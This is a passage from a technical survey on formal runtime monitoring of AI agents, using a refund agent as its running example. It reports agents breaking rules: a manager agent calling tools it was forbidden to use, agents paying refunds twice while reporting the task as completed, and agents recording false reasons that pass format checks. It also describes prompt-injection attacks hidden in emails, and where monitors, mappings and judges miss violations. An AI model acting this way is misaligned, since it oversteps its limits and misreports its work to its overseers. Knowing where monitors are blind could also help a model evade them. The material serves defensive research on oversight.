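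In a small experiment at IBM, Fournier, Limonad and David (*Agentic AI Process Observability*, 2025) gave a group of three agents the same sum 290 times and applied process discovery to the logs. The manager agent was instructed to delegate all calculations and never to call a tool, but in most runs it called the calculation tools itself. A model built from the most frequent behaviour would have made this violation the standard procedure. In a few runs, another agent used the tool for evaluating parentheses although the sum contained none, which was unusual but harmless.

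Suppose that in 1,000 large refund cases, the agent paid before the approval arrived in 100, and employees refused the refund in 15. A program that builds a process model from these logs and ignores behaviour seen in fewer than 5% of cases would include the early payments and leave out the refusals. If that model were enforced, the agent could pay without approval and would have no permitted way to close a refused case.

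Lowering the threshold would keep the refusals but also more of the violations. Even a larger log does not contain everything that is allowed. Fournier and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of them. For a branch that occurs once in 500 runs, the same formula gives about 1,500. The problem is worse with agents because they seldom take exactly the same path twice. Cho and colleagues counted 1,521 different paths in 1,824 retail runs, so at least two thirds of the runs took a path that no other run took. A monitor that permitted only paths already in the log would block most of these runs.

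There is also a theoretical obstacle, because a log contains only runs that happened, with no examples marked as forbidden. Cho and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's classic 1967 result that, in general, no method can identify a set of permitted sequences from positive examples alone, however many it receives. A discovery program therefore has to guess the boundary between permitted and forbidden runs, and the result depends as much on how it merges states as on the shop's rules. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) acknowledges that process mining has not yet defined "what mined event evidence should authorize action".

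A mined model can still serve as a first draft. In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, Anderson and Reza (2026) propose that software designers import a recorded trace, delete the incidental steps, and mark each remaining step as required or disallowed. They tested the check on a small web service with three kinds of deliberate deviation, including one that let the front end bypass a service and query the database directly. The check flagged 18,912 of 100,000 requests. It found 7,445 disallowed operations, so a model mined from the same traffic would probably have included the bypass as ordinary behaviour.

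## What state machines cannot express

In Anderson and Reza's work, designers mark each step of a recorded trace as required or disallowed. Many of a shop's rules do not have this form, because they concern how often a step happens, whose order it affects, how much time has passed or whether a reason is good enough. Some of these rules need more memory than a finite state machine has, some need information that event names leave out, and some need a judgement that no formal notation can supply.

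### Order and parity

"Identification before order access" is a rule about the order of steps, and LTLf can express it. The matching state machine has three states: nobody identified, customer identified, and violated.

In principle, a short formula can require an enormous machine. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) gives the machine's worst-case size as double-exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from tracking which parts of the formula the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The second comes from making the machine deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one state. Rules about the past, such as "at every order access, an identification has already happened", avoid one of the two exponentials, but rewriting an LTLf formula in this form can itself cause exponential growth. In practice, the machines are often small, as *DeepDFA* (2026) notes.

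Now suppose an employee must audit every second refund that an agent pays out, before the agent pays the next one. The trace is the agent's whole log rather than a single case. A state machine can express this rule:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | issue_refund | Odd |
| Odd | issue_refund | Audit due |
| Audit due | audit | Even |
| Audit due | issue_refund | Violated |

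The log may end in Even or Odd. Employees may also make extra spot checks, which leave both of those states unchanged.

LTLf cannot express the audit rule. For every LTLf formula, there is a number of repetitions of a block of events beyond which adding another doesn't change whether the trace satisfies the formula. Under the audit rule, another repetition can always change the result. If a trace repeats the block "issue_refund, audit" and ends with one unaudited refund, that refund is odd-numbered and needs no audit after an even number of blocks, but is even-numbered and needs one after an odd number. Each added block therefore changes whether the trace satisfies the rule, however long the trace is. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) illustrates this limit with the simplest such rule, that a sequence must have even length. It also explains that a program can decide whether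 a given state machine has an equivalent in temporal logic.

The spot checks make the rule hard to express in LTLf. If employees audited only every second refund, the latest audit would show where the count stood, and an LTLf formula could require two refunds between audits.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, use a stronger logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf. With r for a refund and a for an audit, the audit rule becomes:

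`(a* r a* r a)* a* (r a*)?`

The star means "any number of times" and the question mark "at most once". LDLf can express every rule that a finite state machine can, and it has the same computational complexity as LTLf. It can also express rules that take effect only after another rule has been broken. For example, an agent that has paid a refund without approval might have to report this to an employee. According to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, LTLf is too weak for this in general because it cannot always describe which unfinished traces could still satisfy a given LTLf formula.

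### Counting approvals

Suppose a café chain returns a batch of coffee machines, and the employee approves several refunds before the agent pays the first. The shop's rule is that refunds never exceed approvals. No finite state machine can express this rule unless somebody sets a maximum number of unused approvals.

To prove this, suppose a machine with k states could do it. Run it on k + 1 traces, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k approvals. The machine has only k states, so at least two of these traces, with m and n approvals (m < n), leave it in the same state. Now append n refunds to both. The trace with n approvals is permitted and the trace with m approvals is not, but the machine gives the same result for both because it was in the same state when the refunds began. Gu and Zhu give an equivalent proof for approvals and executions of a task.

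A Petri net needs only one extra place, which holds the unused approvals. Each approval adds a mark and each refund removes one. If the place starts empty, then at any moment:

`marks = approvals − refunds ≥ 0`

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so refunds can never exceed approvals. With a limit of ten unused approvals, a state machine could enforce the rule with eleven states, one for each number from 0 to 10. With a limit of 1,000 it would need 1,001 states, while the net would still need only one place to count them. A place can also enforce a budget. If it starts with 50 marks and loses one at each refund, it permits at most 50 refunds, although the agent may run out of budget before finishing its work.

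Running such a net takes little computation, because a program only adds and subtracts marks. Analysing every possible run can take an extraordinary amount. The reachability problem is to decide whether a net can ever reach a particular distribution of marks. It is Ackermann-complete, as the title of *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) states (vector addition systems are another way of writing Petri nets). The Ackermann function grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the problem's difficulty.

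Workflow nets are easier to check, but still hard. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) proves that testing soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the net. All these results concern nets in general. If the shop limits how many marks each place can hold, the net has finitely many states and a program can search them, although state explosion can still make the search impractical.

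### The order and its owner

If a customer named Anna identifies herself and the agent then opens an order that belongs to Ben, the event names are still identify_customer and get_order, in the correct sequence. Every model discussed so far that reads only event names therefore accepts the trace. These models cannot check that the order belongs to the identified customer, because that rule depends on data inside the events.

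A state machine would need a separate state for each customer it might have to remember, and the designer would have to extend it whenever a new customer registered. First-order temporal logic uses variables instead:

`G ∀o (get_order(o) → ONCE identified(owner(o)))`

In words, for every order o that the agent opens, the owner of o has identified herself at some earlier point in the case. ONCE means "at some point in the past". The function owner stands for a query to the shop's database and is not part of the trace.

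The formula still allows the agent to open both Anna's and Ben's orders once both have identified themselves in the same case, perhaps because they share a phone. A shop that wants to limit the agent to the most recently identified customer's orders would have to specify that.

*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) uses the same kind of look-up to check that phone apps send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. The variables in its rules range only over values that occur in the trace, so the monitor never has to try every possible phone number. This restriction means that some rules cannot be expressed, such as one about all the numbers missing from the contact list.

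Privacy rules often take the same form. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) formalises the rule that an app may use a person's data for a given purpose only if that person has already consented to that app using the data for that purpose. A program can enforce this rule by blocking any use without consent, provided that the app always asks the program for permission before processing the data.

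### One recorded trace and all possible runs

Checking a data rule on a finished trace is usually easy. With Elkoussy and Perez's method of substituting values from the trace, a rule that relates 20 orders to 3 customers takes 60 tests. Each additional variable multiplies the number of tests, and Bauer and colleagues prove that checking a trace is PSPACE-complete for formulas of any length. But a shop's rules seldom have more than a few variables.

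Deciding in the middle of a run whether a violation has become unavoidable is much harder. A monitor can always do this for rules in ordinary temporal logic. But Bauer and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable for their first-order logic over traces that may continue forever. No program can answer it correctly in every case, so no monitor for this logic can be complete. Bauer and colleagues built a sound monitor, whose final verdicts are always correct, but it may miss some violations that have already become unavoidable.

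Verifying a process before deployment means accounting for every possible run. In *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012), Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues study processes that read and change a database and receive new values from outside, as a refund process does whenever a customer places an order. They prove that verifying such processes is undecidable in general. Roughly, a database that can grow without limit can serve as the memory of an ordinary computer, and no program can predict what every program will eventually do.

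The problem becomes decidable under certain restrictions. One allows a run to see infinitely many values, as long as the number in the database at any one time stays below a fixed limit and the rules follow a value only while it stays there. A refund process could meet this restriction if it deleted each case's data on closing the case, but not if it kept every past order number for comparison. No algorithm can decide for every process whether it meets the restriction, but there are simpler conditions that guarantee it and can be checked from the process description.

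*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) extends LTLf with data and targets rules similar to the shop's, for example that only eligible customers receive a discount. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is the infinite number of states. The shop may therefore have no way to prove in advance that the process can never open the wrong order, even though a short program can check every order access in yesterday's log against the order's owner.

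### Deadlines

The trace "issue_refund, notify" looks the same whether the notification took a minute or a week. To check that a notification arrives within 24 hours, the log needs times and the rule needs a clock. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the temporal operators:

`G (issue_refund → F[0, 86400] notify)`

The numbers are seconds, and 86,400 seconds are 24 hours. A monitor can only report a missed deadline of this kind. The shop could enforce a related rule, that an approval expires after 24 hours:

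`G (issue_refund → ONCE[0, 86400] approved)`

This rule looks backwards from the refund, so a program can decide it before the money leaves and refuse the call.

*Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating agents, uses a logic that combines such intervals with variables. Maris passes the log to MonPoly, an existing monitor that searches for violations. If it finds none, the action may proceed.

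### Contracts with data, counters and clocks

ContrAgent, the monitoring framework that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, brings data, counts and times into rules for agents without giving up finite state machines. It does this in two steps. At each event, ordinary code answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and the state machine then reads only the answers. The questions can cover:

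- the tool and its arguments, such as whether a refund is at most 42 dollars;
- a comparison with a stored value, such as whether the customer number in a call equals the one from the identification;
- a count, such as whether the agent has made at most two transfers;
- the time since an earlier event.

The counters and stored values are outside the state machine, so the machine stays small no matter how high the counts go. The software adds the time test, which is not part of the formal model.

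Each question in the published list compares a count with a fixed number. "At most two transfers" fits this form, but "refunds never exceed approvals" compares two counts that both change, so a developer would have to add a question about their difference. The code that maintains the counters would then serve the same purpose as the Petri net's extra place.

Whether a program can check a rule about an order's owner depends on which data it can reach. If get_order takes only an order number, the call contains no customer number to compare. For τ²-Bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the sequence of calls. They left out rules that need facts from the database.

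They tested live enforcement on SOPBench, with 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven areas. Each cell below is an average over the areas, for an agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

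With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's rate of correct blocking fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

Detection was less complete on recorded runs. ContrAgent detected 75.1% of the violations in 5,435 runs that broke a SOPBench procedure. When it was told correctly whether the forbidden action had succeeded, which was the most influential fact, it still detected only 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rules in the library didn't cover the missed violations, and that misread facts caused almost none of the misses.

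### Treating like customers alike

Two customers return the same model of coffee machine after ten days, with the same fault. The agent refunds one and refuses the other. Either trace on its own could be correct, and the unfairness appears only when somebody puts them side by side. Rules that relate several traces are called hyperproperties. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, use a logic named HyperLTL, in which variables stand for whole traces. In that style, the fairness rule reads:

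`∀π ∀π′ (similar(π, π′) → (refunded(π) ↔ refunded(π′)))`

A rule may require that any two similar cases either both end in a refund or both end without one. A monitor that reads one trace at a time and keeps no record of earlier traces cannot check this rule.

A monitor for ordinary rules can usually discard a trace after checking it. A monitor for hyperproperties has to store earlier traces and compare each new one with them, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains, so memory use and computing time can both grow with every case. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce both by discarding traces that add no new requirement. If every customer must receive the same answer, the monitor needs to keep only the first trace. It has to store an answer for each kind of case it has seen if the rule requires the same answer only for similar customers.

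Even a monitor with unlimited memory cannot give a final verdict on some hyperproperties. Suppose a rule requires that for every refused customer there is a similar customer whose case an employee reviewed. As long as new cases keep arriving, the monitor can never report a final violation, because a matching review may still come. It can never report final success either, because the next refusal may lack a match.

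*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a system's decisions as one long sequence, so a comparison between cases becomes a data rule about a single trace. The monitor stores every decision. When a new one arrives, it searches for earlier decisions with a similar input and a different outcome, and passes any it finds to a human. Checking each new decision against every earlier one would take almost 50 million comparisons over 10,000 refund decisions, so the researchers developed faster methods. On image classifiers with up to 150,500 input values, their monitors took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

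A contradictory pair proves that the system does not always treat similar cases alike, but a clean record does not prove that it does, because the pair of customers that would expose the inconsistency may not have appeared yet. The monitor also cannot determine which of the two decisions was wrong. If the first coffee-machine refund was a mistake, treating the second customer the same way would repeat it. Somebody also has to define "similar", and if the measure includes the customer's postcode, the agent can treat two neighbourhoods differently without raising an alarm.

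Comparing groups takes less memory than comparing individuals. To compare approval rates in two countries, the shop needs only the number of requests and approvals in each. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such comparisons, with operators for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of approval given the applicant's group. Comparing rates between countries would not reveal the case of the two coffee-machine customers if both live in the same country.

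### Whether the stated reason is adequate

Suppose the agent must record a reason before it pays a refund. A program can check that the field contains one of the permitted categories. If the agent enters "damaged in transit" for an undamaged coffee machine that the customer dislikes, the entry passes the check. The agent took a permitted step at the right time but recorded a false reason.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) argues that a process engine cannot check whether an agent's classification is correct, using an example from quality control in drug manufacturing. When raw material is contaminated, an agent must classify the problem as minor, major or critical, and critical problems must be reported to the authorities. The engine can check that the agent chose one of the three classes and that a report follows if it chose "critical".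 If the agent labels a critical contamination "minor", these checks pass and nobody informs the authorities. The case also goes down the wrong branch, where every later step may follow the rules.

Rombach and colleagues describe a trade-off in which simple format checks are easy to verify but catch little, while a condition such as "the corrective action addresses the root cause" would catch a great deal but has no formal test. As a middle course, a program can check some of the facts that should hold if an agent's reason is good. Elkoussy and Perez use a rule that every name, file path or number in an agent's answer must have appeared in an earlier tool result. A similar rule for the shop could require the reason to cite a photograph or carrier's report that the agent has retrieved. This would expose an invented report, but it would accept a real photograph of an undamaged machine.

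One reply to the argument is to add a judge, either a second language model or a person, who reads the reason and the evidence and produces one of two events, "reason adequate" or "reason inadequate". The state machine then permits issue_refund only after "reason adequate". Gu and Zhu class such judgements as uncontrollable events, so the process also needs a proper way to end after a negative judgement.

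The program can guarantee that no refund goes out unless the judge accepts the reason, but how often the verdict is right depends on the judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests have an inadequate reason, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the inadequate reasons and 5% of the adequate ones. It accepts 5 bad reasons and rejects 45 good ones. If the agent may reword a rejected reason and try twice more, and the errors are independent, the chance that a bad reason eventually passes rises from 5% to about 14%. The state machine can at least limit the number of attempts.

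In the SOPBench results, the judging model blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones, so a low rate of wrong acceptances is not enough. The model was judging written procedures rather than the quality of reasons, so its error rate does not carry over to the shop. But for rules that a program can check exactly, ContrAgent achieved everything the judge did with far fewer wrong refusals, so it makes sense to use the judge only for the part of a rule that depends on meaning.

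Judges do better where meaning matters more. R-Judge contains 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent's rules found 87.0% of the unsafe runs, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. However, AgentAuditor, which gives a newer judging model access to relevant past cases, did better than the rules. Xiao and colleagues report that the runs their rules missed were unsafe in meaning rather than in procedure.

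Rombach and colleagues propose using the agent's uncertainty to decide when a person takes over. One method, conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers to produce a set of labels that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If the set for a new contamination contains both "major" and "critical", the case goes to a person. The 95% holds only on average and only if new cases resemble the past ones, so an unfamiliar kind of contamination could still receive a single, wrong label.

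### The seven rules compared

Rules that involve counting, data or time each require a different extension to a state machine. These extensions do not fall into a single order of expressive power, and a real refund policy may need all three.

| Rule | What can express it | Why less is not enough | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification before order access | LTLf | The rule depends on earlier events | The state machine can be double-exponentially large |
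| An audit of every second refund | State machine, LDLf | LTLf cannot tell odd from even | Same complexity as LTLf |
| Refunds never exceed approvals | Petri net with one extra place | A finite machine runs out of states | Reachability is Ackermann-complete |
| The order belongs to the identified customer | First-order temporal logic | Event names omit the customer | Verifying all runs is undecidable with unrestricted data |
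| A notification within 24 hours | Temporal logic with time intervals | Order does not show duration | The log needs accurate times |
| Like customers receive like treatment | HyperLTL | Each trace may look correct alone | The monitor must store past cases |
| The stated reason is adequate | No formal rule; a human or model must judge | Format does not show truth | The judge's error rate |

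## Whether the monitor sees what really happened

When a judge wrongly accepts a reason, the log records "reason adequate", and the monitor applies its rules as if that were true. Simpler events can also be recorded wrongly. Either error breaks the fourth of the five premises behind a guarantee, that the recorded events match what really happened.

### From raw calls to process events

An event mapping translates the tool calls in an agent's log into the activities used in the shop's rules. It takes a call with its arguments and result, and returns a process event, such as a refund of 340 euros for order 7, or nothing if the call is irrelevant to the process.

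The mapping is needed because one activity can take many forms. In an example from *VIGIL* (2026), an agent can read a file with a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. *CAVA* (2026) defines a mapping from shell, browser and programming interface events to a standard record, which includes the operation, the systems it touches and whether it is reversible. Approvals refer to a fingerprint of this record instead of the command's raw text, so an approval can stay valid after a harmless rewording.

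A mapping can fail in four ways, with different effects on the approval rule:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A real refund produces no event | An unapproved refund goes unnoticed |
| A refund event appears without a refund | The monitor blocks the real refund later |
| A real approval produces no event | The monitor blocks a proper refund |
| An approval event appears without an approval | An unapproved refund passes |

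Gu and Zhu say the interface that does the mapping is the part "most prone to error" in practice. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) report an example from their own work in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their program classified tools by keywords, and at first it counted any tool with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. Those letters also occur in invite_user_to_slack, so 595 calls that added people to or removed them from a chat workspace counted as approvals, and each one switched off the rules for the rest of its run.

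### One tool, many activities

If the refund agent works through a web browser instead of calling issue_refund, the raw event is a click at some position on the payment provider's page. The same click could issue a refund, cancel one or close a window. Shell commands are similarly ambiguous, because one command can start a program that takes many different actions.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) infers the actions from what a command does when it runs. The software executes each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its requests to the operating system, while a local proxy holds back outgoing network traffic. The software then translates the recording into eleven kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy. If the policy permits them, the software makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic.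 Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the data. Tether can't determine exactly which data a program used, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms.

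On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack in the runs it could fully trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. These figures exclude runs that depended on untraced systems, such as databases, and attacks that were harmful only in their meaning. Both exclusions matter for a shop. None of the eleven actions is a refund, so Tether would report a refund as data going to the payment provider, and the shop would still need to map the contents of that request to an order and an amount.

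### An approval that leaves no event

An employee who writes "fine, refund her" in the company chat has approved the refund, but no tool call records it. Kekatos and colleagues studied 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to get the customer's consent before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change, but none of the benchmark's 26 tools records such permission, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss it every time.

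One remedy is to have a language model read the conversation and label each turn. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this to build a process model from chats, using labels such as request_confirmation. Such labels are good enough for finding test cases, but a monitor that relied on them would inherit the labelling model's mistakes. Another remedy is a tool like Agent-C's action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record the customer's consent, but nothing stops the agent from calling it after the customer has said no.

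### A refund that may or may not have happened

When a call to issue_refund times out, the refund may never have run, may still be running, or may have finished without yet showing up in a query. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes these three cases, which can look identical from outside. Retrying is right if the refund never ran, but otherwise it refunds the customer twice.

The refund table moves the case to Refunded as soon as the agent makes the call, so the monitor blocks any retry. This prevents a double payment, but if the first payment never ran, the customer is notified of a refund that never arrives. A mapping that recorded the refund only after a success message would allow the retry, and the shop might refund 680 euros for a 340-euro coffee machine.

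*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such failures in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. When a write had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually queried the service before retrying. When the write was still in progress, the query found nothing, and the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

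Li proves that no amount of querying solves this without a known limit on the delay. An agent that always eventually retries a payment that never ran will also retry one that takes longer than the agent waits, because it observes the same things in both cases until it retries. Waiting works if the limit is short. A program that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, but waiting an hour got only 84% right when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

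An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a request safe to retry. The caller attaches the key to the request, and the service carries out at most one request with each key. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

The application should therefore choose the key. In *RetryBench*, the model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also contained an invalid one labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. But a retry that falls into the next window gets a new key, and the provider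 would treat it as a new refund.

The process model also needs a state for actions whose outcome is unclear. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes an event format that can record such an outcome as "unknown" until it is resolved. In the refund table, this would be an extra state between Approved and Refunded. From there, the agent could query the payment or retry it with the same key, but could not notify the customer. The rule against double refunds would then count distinct keys instead of calls.

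### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues also tested how much a formal monitor can achieve with the recordings that researchers already have. They ran no agents. They replayed runs from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in emails and other data, and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that reach a harmful step through a series of innocent-looking calls. The monitor was MonPoly, which checks first-order temporal logic with time intervals. Each of the five rules requires an approval at some point before a risky type of action:

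- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data outside
- operating a device or changing a configuration

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Two other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same number of STAC chains, so a bug in MonPoly probably doesn't explain the result. In AgentDojo, the rules raised an alarm before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. But blocking every flagged action would interfere with almost a third of ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, not for blocking.

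The false alarms come mainly from missing approval events in the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, and only six STAC chains do. Without recorded approvals, the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer, so a list of suspicious words in tool names would give the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where honest users also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

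Better extraction would not recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. STAC includes several user messages per chain, and a search of their text found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three. Neither collection contains timestamps, so neither can be used to test rules with deadlines. On logs the researchers wrote themselves, MonPoly applied a 24-hour limit correctly, accepting a data export 12 hours after consent and rejecting the same export after 48 hours.

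The results also depend on how tools are mapped to classes. The keyword program assigned 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools to exactly the right class. Across the original mapping and three alternatives, the monitor flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of ordinary runs.

### Rules that use the data in the trace

Rules about data did better than rules about types of action. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the approval rule for transfers with a narrower one, which flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account records. In the office tasks, they flagged an email only if its recipient had not appeared in a directory field:

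| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The percentages for ordinary runs come from only 25 banking and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's archive, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs. They could not have added any, because each flags only a subset of what the broader rule flags. But they also miss some attacks that the broader rule catches, which lowers the detection rate in banking by about nine percentage points. Such rules also assume that the trace is accurate, and content that an attacker has planted in it can mislead a monitor that relies on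 it.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields. The coffee-machine refund might look like this:

| Fields | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | 3 March 14:02:07, session 58 |
| actor, tool, action | refund agent, issue_refund, payment |
| object, recipient | order 7, the card that paid for it |
| source, trust_domain | order database, internal |
| approval_id | approval 31 |
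| state_before, state_after | approved, refunded |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. According to the researchers, the software around the agent has all twelve fields at the moment of the call. That can't be quite right for state_after, because the software gets it only from the result, and may not get it at all after a timeout. The fields are also useless if they are empty, so a benchmark has to give its simulated user a chance to approve.

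*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes raw agent logs as unstructured text with no common standard, though some companies have begun to adopt the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

### Between the check and the action

A record can be complete and accurate when the monitor reads it but out of date by the time the payment is made. Suppose that at 14:02:07 the monitor reads that approval 31 is valid. A second later, the employee withdraws the approval because the returned parcel does not contain the product, and at 14:02:09 the payment goes out. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents are prone to it because a model may read an order, make other calls for a while and then act on what it read.

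*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the check and the action in a single tool that runs both without interruption. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this measure, rewritten prompts and a monitor for risky pairs of calls together reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

A program could also refuse to act whenever something has changed since the agent last looked. But most changes are harmless, such as a colleague adding a note to the order. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often different guards block an action that is still safe. They took 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and paired changes that make each operation unsafe with changes that don't. On a real database, they made the change between the agent's reading and its write:

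| Guard | Blocks the write if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global | any tracked data has changed | 100% |
| Version | the record's version number has changed | 80% |
| Condition | a condition for the action no longer holds | 0% |

No guard let an unsafe write through in these tests. The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, because the version guard blocks a write after any change to the record itself but not after changes elsewhere.

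The condition guard works because the check and the write are a single database command. For the refund, it could be:

```
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'paying'
WHERE order_id = 7 AND status = 'approved'
```

If the employee has withdrawn the approval, the command changes nothing and the refund stops. When a program instead checked the conditions first and wrote with a separate command, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. The researchers had deliberately timed each change to fall in the gap between the two commands. When changes came at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, so such accidents are rare, but someone who can time a change could exploit the gap.

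The version guard can fail if the agent supplies the version number. A model can misstate the number, and if a harmful change happens to raise the record to the misstated version, the write passes. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions on proposals from three small models. Most came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the software instead stored the version at the time of reading, no unsafe write passed.

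The condition guard checks only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that the list didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them, because they changed the record. Conditions in another system are also a problem. When the program checked authorization in a separate service and the researchers revoked it just before the write, the overall rate of unsafe writes was 9.1%.

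The explanation given with a block also affects whether the agent retries the unsafe action. When the message mentioned only a changed version and the agent saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

### Keeping the record true

Gu and Zhu's safety proof applies to a running system only if the net's state continues to match the system's. For that, the software must handle calls and outside events one at a time. Each action must take effect and be recorded in a single step, with no outside event in between. The software may record an outside event only after it has happened.

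Mapping tool calls to business events is almost trivial when each tool has one purpose and named, typed arguments. If issue_refund is the only way to pay a refund, and it takes an order number and an amount, the monitor can read the event directly from the call. A refund agent has little need for a shell or a browser, and leaving them out avoids the hardest part of the problem.

The tools should also write the record themselves, because the agent's account of events may be wrong. The payment tool can store the provider's response, and the approval system can store the decision and the employee's name. Gu and Zhu suggest that a human decision take effect only through an authenticated interface. An employee who wrote "Fine, refund her" in the company chat would then still have to enter the decision in the approval system before it took effect.

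Finally, the payment tool should read the state again just before it pays. It can reserve the approval with a single database command that sets the status to "paying", but that command can't include the payment itself because the provider is a separate system. The tool then sends the payment with a key derived from that approval, and records the refund when the provider confirms it. If the request times out, the status stays at "paying" and the tool retries with the same key. An employee who tries to withdraw the approval during this time gets an error message, because the payment may already have gone through.

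Even this design covers only the effects its designers know about. *World of Workflows* (2026) is a simulated company with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows, which change records out of the agent's sight. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority, so that a later transfer breaks company policy. The tool reports success and doesn't mention the priority, so a correctly written check gives the wrong result.

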